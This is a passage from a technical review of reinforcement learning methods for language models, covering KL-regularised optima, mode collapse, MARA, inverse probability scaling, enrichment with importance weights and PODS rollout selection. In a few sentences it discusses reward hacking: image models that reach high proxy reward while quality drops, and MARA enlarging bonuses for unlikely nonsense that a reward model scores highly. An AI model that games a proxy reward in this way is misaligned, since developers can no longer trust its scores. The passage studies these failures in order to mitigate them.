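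If two responses differ in both reward and probability, β determines which one the optimum prefers. In one of their examples, a common response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The optimum makes them equally likely when β is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. It prefers the common response above this value and the rarer one below it. Doubling both rewards doubles this threshold, so at β = 0.15 the rescaling alone switches the preference from the common response to the rarer one.

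*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which doesn't contradict this account because the two papers use "mode collapse" differently. The proof shows that every response the reference policy can give keeps a nonzero probability under the optimum. A response with probability 10^−43 meets that condition, but in practice it will never be sampled.

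The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It leaves rewards below a threshold unchanged. Among the responses at or above the threshold, it picks the one most likely under the reference policy as an anchor z, and gives each good response y the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

π_ref(y) then cancels in the formula for the optimum, so every good response gets the same probability. This is the rule for log-probabilities with c = 1, applied only to good responses.

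Suppose the reference policy gives two correct responses probabilities of 30% and 20%, and an incorrect one 50%. With right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 58.9%, 39.3% and 1.8%. MARA raises the second response's reward from 1 to 1.10, which changes these probabilities to 49.2%, 49.2% and 1.5%. The reward variance under the reference policy rises only from 0.25 to 0.27, so variance is a poor guide to how much the method changes the optimum.

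MARA can change the order of the rewards. When two responses both pass the threshold, the rarer one gets the higher reward, even if its original reward was lower. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from the current batch. This choice affects the reward gap between responses above and below the threshold, but not the gap between two responses above it.

### What the experiments show

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With the usual reward, all but one run across several values of β ended up always giving the same answer. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and still learned the format.

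The optimum cannot fully explain the collapse under the usual reward. Both answers had the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the initial model's odds between 1 and 2. Most runs collapsed to 1, which the model favoured from the start, but the rest presumably collapsed to 2. That points to the training process, which can settle on one of several equally rewarded responses by chance. A KL penalty as weak as 0.001 corrects such drift very slowly. MARA may help by changing the optimum, by counteracting the drift, or both.

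For open-ended questions, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts for three epochs. They counted an answer as "good" if its reward was in an upper percentile of the batch. They implemented MARA on top of RLOO, which avoids the rescaling problem because it does not divide by the standard deviation. They used a second reward model to score the results on new prompts, and also counted how many of ten answers differed in substance.

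| Method | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, penalty KL(π‖π_ref) | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, penalty KL(π_ref‖π) | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the separate reward model's score and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. With the usual penalty, MARA's advantage over RLOO is within the noise on both measures. With the reversed penalty, it is about twice the standard error of the difference. The improvement is therefore clearest with the reversed penalty, but the theory behind MARA's even optimum covers the usual penalty and explains the reversed one less well.

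The third test used a language model that writes molecules as strings of text. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average than REINVENT, an established method. On one task, MARA found 6,834 molecules to REINVENT's 6,569 at the lower of two quality thresholds, and 1,796 to 1,614 at the higher one. But the advantage depended on a scaling setting. On the other task at the higher threshold, MARA led by 1,235 to 1,098 in the main comparison, but with each method at its best setting, REINVENT led by 1,488 to 1,404.

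### Is the new target better?

Any policy that gives some probability to exactly the same responses as π_ref is the KL-regularised optimum for some reward. Leading to a simple optimum therefore doesn't justify a transformation without a separate reason to want that policy.

The methods lead to different optima. In the running example at β = 0.25, the best response is 3.3 times as likely as the second-best under the optimum for the raw rewards. This ratio is 2.7 for quantiles, 1.7 for the log-sigmoid reward with a baseline of 0.6, and 1 for MARA if both responses pass the threshold. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another target, in which probability is proportional to reward. Without a KL penalty, the ratio under that target would be 1.5.

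The papers also differ on what is wrong with raw rewards. Wang and colleagues trust the reward gaps enough to convert them into probabilities, whereas Balashankar and colleagues keep only the ranking. Balashankar and colleagues show that scores and quantiles diverge by different amounts on different prompts, and take this as evidence that reward models are miscalibrated. But a correct reward could show the same pattern, because it need not be uniformly distributed. One prompt may have many excellent answers and a few terrible ones, while another has only mediocre answers.

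Discarding the gaps between rewards is risky when some bad responses are much more harmful than others. A dull answer to one prompt and a dangerous answer to another can both have a quantile of 0.05, so training on quantiles creates the same incentive to avoid each.

Win rates cannot settle the matter either, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. A method that maximises the average quantile will naturally do well on them. Balashankar and colleagues' method also achieved a higher average score from the judge model on the helpfulness task, which provides some independent support.

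A different problem with MARA's target is that it favors long responses, because it gives every good response the same probability. A language model can phrase a correct answer in an enormous number of ways, and most of these are long. If each additional token multiplied the number of good responses by 1.1, adding 100 tokens would multiply it by almost 14,000. A policy that gave them all equal probability would hardly ever answer briefly. Developers probably want probability spread evenly over different ideas rather than different strings of text, but MARA can't distinguish the two.

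The reference policy also protects against errors in the reward, so reducing its influence can lead to reward hacking. *GARDO* (2025) reports that image models trained with GRPO and no KL penalty reached a high proxy reward but scored poorly on quality and diversity measures not used in training. Adding a penalty reduced this reward hacking, but the proxy reward was more than 10 points lower for the same amount of computation. *GARDO* therefore applies the penalty selectively. *SAGE* also keeps a reference policy to protect against reward errors, but reshapes it according to the model's uncertainty so that it restricts less common ways of reasoning less.

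Setting c = 1 for every response removes this protection, because fluent text and gibberish with the same reward become equally likely. MARA reduces this risk by changing the rewards only of responses above the threshold. But if a reward model scores nonsense highly, MARA adds a bonus that is larger the less likely the nonsense was. At β = 0.04, a response whose log-probability is 50 below the anchor's gets an extra 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer in a right-or-wrong task.

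The reward may also be the wrong thing to change. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the loss of variety to the usual KL divergence and argue for other ways of measuring distance from the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the type of divergence less important than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Comparing optima alone cannot resolve this disagreement, because the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment seems to have come partly from the training process.

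*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity reward to an accuracy reward, partly to ensure that rewards vary within each GRPO group. A term that creates this variance must depend on the response as well as the prompt, so it changes the optimum when the KL penalty has a fixed strength. Even without a penalty, it makes the most diverse of several equally accurate responses the only optimal one. The paper nevertheless describes the term as reward shaping in the tradition of Ng and colleagues, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

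## Weighting rewards by probability, and correcting for it

Dividing each reward by the probability of its response is a more direct way to use probabilities than GRPOVI's. It greatly raises the rewards of good responses that the policy rarely gives. Suppose the initial policy gives one response with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.05, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and every other response has a reward of 0. Division turns the first two rewards into 2 and 18, which raises the reward variance about 60-fold, from 0.24 to 14.6.

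The division also reverses the ranking, so the unregularised optimum switches from the first response to the second. A KL penalty of normal strength doesn't prevent this. With the original rewards and β = 0.25, the KL-regularised optimum makes the first response about 15 times as likely as the second. With the divided rewards, β would have to be about 7 for the two responses to be equally likely.

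### Dividing by the current policy's probabilities

If the probabilities come from the current policy instead, the boost shrinks as a response becomes more common. Sinha, Elango and Liu call this inverse probability scaling (IPS) in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They show that training with it settles at a policy where each response's probability is proportional to its reward.

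The proof starts from the gradient for a tabular policy, π(y)·(r(y) − V), where V is the average reward. IPS replaces r(y) with r(y)/π(y) and treats the denominator as a constant when it computes the gradient. The average reward becomes Σ π(y)·r(y)/π(y), which is simply the sum S of all the rewards. The gradient is then

π(y) · (r(y)/π(y) − S) = r(y) − π(y)·S

This is zero when π(y) = r(y)/S. Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to this point if no reward is negative and at least one is positive.

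In the running example, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the final probabilities are 41%, 27%, 23% and 9%. This policy's average original reward is 0.66, compared with 0.9 for a policy that always gives the best response.

When the four responses are equally likely, IPS turns their rewards into 3.6, 2.4, 2 and 0.8, which raises the variance from 0.0625 to 1. At the final policy, every adjusted reward is 2.2, so the variance is zero and training stops. The average adjusted reward is 2.2 throughout, so a developer who monitors it will see no progress.

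A prompt-only shift changes the policy that IPS converges to, but not the optimum of the RLHF objective. Adding 1 to each reward in the example changes the final probabilities to 31%, 26%, 24% and 19%. IPS is therefore poorly suited to reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have an arbitrary zero point and may be negative.

With a KL penalty, training converges to the policy for which r(y)/π(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. This policy lies between the reward-proportional policy and the reference policy. In the example, a penalty with β = 0.25 lowers the best response's probability only slightly, from 40.9% to 39.3%.

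Sinha and colleagues present IPS as the fix for a flaw in the usual objective. Because the ordinary gradient contains the factor π(y), likely responses get larger updates, and they argue that this makes collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, even with equal rewards and no sampling noise. This overstates the case, because if all outcomes have the same reward, none has an advantage and the average update is zero. If some responses are incorrect, chance can start a collapse among the correct ones, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* shows. If one response has a strictly higher reward than all others, the unregularised optimum is to always give that response.

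### Inverse probability scaling in practice

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so Sinha and colleagues apply IPS to outcomes, such as the final answer, rather than whole responses. This avoids MARA's preference for long responses, but it requires a program to detect when two responses have the same outcome. Their version of GRPO estimates an outcome's probability as the share of responses in the group that reach it, then divides the reward by that share or a minimum value ε, whichever is larger.

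The estimate helps only if outcomes recur within a group. If 16 responses have 16 different outcomes, the method multiplies every reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Rare outcomes also get too little credit. An outcome with a probability of 0.5% appears in about 8% of groups of 16, so on average it gets at most about 8% of the credit that the theory assumes.

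Small groups can also shift the endpoint. If two outcomes have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the better one should in theory end up with a probability of 67%. With groups of four, its probability settles at about 81%, even if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, such as finding the causal graphs that fit a set of observations. Valid answers received a reward of 1 and all others 0. The table shows the share of the valid answers that each trained model produced.

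| Task | GRPO | GRPO with IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures from a view of the top | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are far larger than the variation between the five random seeds, but the figure for causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. With groups of four, IPS found only 17.6%, barely more than GRPO. With groups of eight, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 improved the result from 27.5% to 42.0%, even though it made the correction weaker than the theory prescribes. An outcome that appears once in a group of eight has a share of 0.125, so the higher ε reduced its boost from a factor of 8 to 5.

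The effect is clearer in a small grid world with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by only 7. The policy trained with GRPO ended up going almost exclusively to the goal with 35 paths. With IPS, the policy kept visiting both goals, although it settled on a few of the paths to each. In another grid world with four equally good regions, IPS brought the policy about 90% closer to the target distribution than GRPO did, but with 16 regions the improvement was only 29%.

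IPS also found more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, by 7,371 to 5,695 on one drug-design task and by 1,478 to 1 on another. REINVENT found more than 1,000 such molecules on each task in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments. The tasks may not be identical, but this suggests that the baseline's settings or smaller budget explain part of the 1,478-to-1 gap.

### How the choice of samples changes the reward

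An algorithm can also change the effective rewards by changing how often each response enters the update. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace policy-gradient methods to two factors, the probability of a response and its reward. These factors are multiplied, so training on a response twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its reward.

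In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke apply this idea to enrichment. Developers help a model find correct answers, for example by adding hints to the prompt, and then train it to give those answers without hints. The samples come from a helped policy q instead of the policy π, so the average update is

Σ q(y)·r(y)·∇ log π(y) = Σ π(y) · [r(y)·q(y)/π(y)] · ∇ log π(y)

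The right-hand side is an ordinary policy gradient with an effective reward of r(y)·q(y)/π(y).

In their example, the policy gives two correct responses with probabilities of 1% and 4%. With help, these become 10% and 2%. The success rate rises from 5% to 12%, but the two equally correct responses now have effective rewards of 10 and 0.5.

IPS has the same average effect as sampling every response equally often. If q is fixed, the same derivation shows that uncorrected training settles at a policy with probabilities proportional to q(y)·r(y). For right-or-wrong rewards, this policy is q restricted to correct responses, so it keeps q's relative probabilities among them. Kim and Barke show that, in this case, the update points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on q's correct responses. In practice, q often uses the model being trained, so the target changes during training.

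In GRPO, the factor q(y)/π(y) multiplies the average advantage. Subtracting the group mean then changes the average update, because a constant reward gives an average update of zero only when the samples come from π.

### Scale and rotation

Kim and Barke split the average uncorrected update u into αg + d, where g is the true gradient and d is at right angles to it. If û is an estimate of u from a limited number of samples, its expected squared error is

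E‖û − g‖² = (α − 1)²‖g‖² + ‖d‖² + E‖û − u‖²

These terms measure the errors due to scale, rotation and sampling variance.

Without a KL penalty, a constant scale factor changes only the speed of training. With a penalty, it acts like scaling the reward but leaving β unchanged, so a factor of 4 reduces the penalty to a quarter of its intended strength relative to the reward.

Kim and Barke simulated this with a tabular policy that writes four tokens from a vocabulary of three. Sequences that begin with 000 get a reward of 1, those that begin with 11 get 0.5, and all others get 0. The policy starts out uniform, and β is 0.4. When α was above 1, the original objective peaked after about 70 steps and then fell, while the objective with the weakened penalty kept rising, so a developer who monitored only the weakened objective would not have noticed the fall in the original. When α was below 1,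 the reward levelled off much lower.

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives the endpoints. At α = 1, sequences with reward 1 have a total probability of 27% under the optimum, which scores 0.21 on the original objective. At α = 4, their total probability is 98%, but the optimum scores −0.28, below the initial policy's 0.09.

Rotation can change the endpoint even without a penalty. In a second simulation, the helped policy produced sequences worth 0.5 (those beginning with 11) 4.3 times as often as the original policy did, and sequences worth 1 less than half as often. This made their effective rewards 2.15 and 0.46. Training on these samples without correction levelled off at a reward of 0.5, while training with the true gradient eventually reached the best sequences. Kim and Barke used exact gradients and equal step lengths, so neither noise nor speed can explain the difference.

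The trap persists once the policy has settled. When the policy almost always writes 11, the effective reward is close to 0.5 for those sequences but only about 0.22 for the best ones, so more training of the same kind cannot get it out. A helped policy that favours the best responses would have the opposite effect and could lead training past a mediocre response.

Different scale factors on different prompts can also produce a rotation. Kim and Barke point out that GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts has this effect.

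### Importance weights and their variance

The exact correction is to multiply each response's contribution by the importance weight π(y)/q(y). For the two correct responses with effective rewards of 10 and 0.5, the weights are 0.1 and 2, which restore both rewards to 1. The average update then equals the true gradient for any q that gives every rewarded response some probability.

The correction adds variance, which can grow exponentially with response length. A response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the weight of a 1,000-token response has a variance of about 21,000. In Kim and Barke's preliminary experiments with a language model, the weights often exceeded the software's limit of e^20, about 485 million.

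High variance can change the final policy even when the average update is exact. In another simulation, the policy initially produced the best sequences 62% of the time, but the helped policy produced them only 0.003% of the time. Nearly every batch contained none of them, and when one appeared, its weight was about 20,000. With 16 samples per step, more than 80% of the 256 corrected runs ended with an average reward below 0.9, compared with 5.5% with 256 samples per step. Every run that sampled from the policy itself succeeded.

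Many algorithms therefore use a partial correction. PPO corrects for the change in each token's probability but not for changes in the probabilities of the tokens before it. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) calculates the effect exactly in a small setting. As the current policy moved away from the one that generated the samples, PPO's average update turned up to 18 degrees away from the true gradient. Full importance weights kept the direction exact, but the variance was about 2.7 times PPO's, and the effective sample size was only about 27% of the actual number of samples. When the two policies were further apart, PPO's update was nearly at right angles to the gradient, and the variance with full weights was roughly ten or more times PPO's.

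### Correcting the samples during generation

Kim and Barke reduce the variance with sequential Monte Carlo, which adjusts the set of samples during generation. The model generates all the responses in parallel, one token at a time, and the algorithm updates the importance weight of each unfinished response. When the weights become too unequal, the algorithm resamples the unfinished responses in proportion to their weights and gives every copy the average weight.

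Suppose four unfinished responses have weights of 3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. On average, the first gets three copies and the others get a third of a copy each, and every copy has a weight of 1. The expected gradient stays exact, but the next token's randomness is spread over four equally weighted responses instead of falling mostly on one. In Kim and Barke's example, this reduces the variance from the next token by a factor of 7/3. But copies of the same response start identically, so the batch is less varied.

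Resampling by importance weight alone would favour responses that are more likely under the original policy, which would partly undo the help. The full method therefore uses a second weight, which estimates how promising an unfinished response is.

Under certain assumptions, Kim and Barke prove that the variance grows roughly in proportion to response length if the number of samples is large enough for that length. For much longer responses, their bound becomes exponential again.

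They tested the method on an artificial task with a success rate of 1 in 100,000, using 512 samples per estimate. Ordinary importance weighting had only 1.13 times the variance of the new method for 24-token responses, but about 3,900 times for 128-token responses. Compared with sampling without help at 128 tokens, ordinary importance weighting had 35 times the variance and the new method had 1/112 of the variance.

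### Where uncorrected training helped

Kim and Barke also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 500 mathematics problems that it solved about 2% of the time. They compared ordinary training with two enriched versions, one uncorrected and one corrected, over 500 steps and three random seeds. The help in the enriched versions came from a language model that was given part of a solution.

Ordinary training was ahead until about step 250, but both enriched versions finished ahead on 300 held-out problems. Ordinary training also made the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, while both enriched versions made it more likely. Kim and Barke's explanation is that ordinary training kept reinforcing the unaided model's few successes, which came from a narrow set of problems. Uncorrected enrichment helped because it put extra weight on correct answers that the model hardly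 ever found by itself.

These results don't establish whether the correction is worth using. The corrected version's lead over ordinary training was statistically significant when accuracy was measured over several attempts, but not for first-attempt accuracy (95% interval −0.21 to 1.12 percentage points). The correction is also not exact in GRPO, which normalises rewards within each group. With an exact correction and unlimited samples, corrected and ordinary training would follow the same path, so their different results must come from limited samples or from GRPO itself.

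### Keeping the responses with the most varied rewards

Selection can also happen after the model generates its responses. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generate n responses to a prompt but train only on the subset of m responses with the greatest reward variance. They cite Razin and colleagues to support this rule. Their method, PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), saves time because hardware can generate many responses in parallel, while updating the policy takes much more memory.

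The selection always consists of some of the best responses and some of the worst. If it contained one response but not another that was further from the mean on the same side, swapping the two would not lower the variance. So after sorting the rewards, the algorithm only has to compare m + 1 combinations.

Xu and colleagues tested PODS in six settings, using models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and questions in mathematics or chemistry. PODS reached 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast in wall-clock time, and often ended with higher accuracy. The largest speed-up may not be due to PODS alone, because in that setting PODS trained on 16 responses per prompt and GRPO on 8.

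In one setting, they also compared PODS with a random selection of the same size, and PODS did better. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) recommends this kind of test because it separates the benefit of the selection rule from the benefit of processing fewer responses.

PODS calculates the advantages from the selected responses and does not weight them to correct for how likely each response was to be selected. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the distribution the policy learns from. Gholipour and colleagues treat results like those from PODS as evidence that selection works in the settings tested, not that it optimises the intended objective.

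With right-or-wrong rewards, the missing correction matters less than one might expect. Suppose there are enough correct and incorrect responses for the selection to contain equal numbers of each. Their advantages are then 1 and −1. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, the average update for a prompt with success rate p is

½ · (∇p/p + ∇p/(1−p)) = ∇p / (2p(1−p))

This has the same direction as the ordinary gradient, so for one prompt with no KL penalty, the selection changes only the speed of training. Five of the six settings had no KL penalty.

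When training uses several prompts, the selection changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. When PODS keeps 16 of 64 responses, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets 3.9 times the weight of one it solves half the time. With GRPO on 16 unselected responses, the ratio is 1.7. This difference in weighting can change the policy that training converges to if the network cannot solve all the prompts at once.

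Random rewards cause a more serious problem. Suppose again that response A always scores 0.6, response B scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the policy produces both equally often. From a large set of responses, PODS would keep only copies of B, half scoring 1 and half scoring 0. Their advantages cancel, so the policy does not move on average, even though A has the higher average reward. The rule-based rewards in Xu and colleagues' experiments don't have this problem, but scores from an AI judge may.

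Importance weights cannot fix this example, because PODS never trains on response A, so there is nothing to reweight. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes dropping responses at random, each with a probability below 1, and giving the remaining ones more weight. A response with a one-in-four chance of being kept counts four times if it is kept. The average update is then the same as for the full group, provided the advantages are also computed from the full group.

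*CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) also keeps the responses with the highest and lowest rewards, but its proof that the gradient is unbiased assumes no such selection. Xu and colleagues tried calculating PODS's advantages from the full group, without reweighting the selected responses, and the model performed worse than when they calculated them from the selected responses alone.
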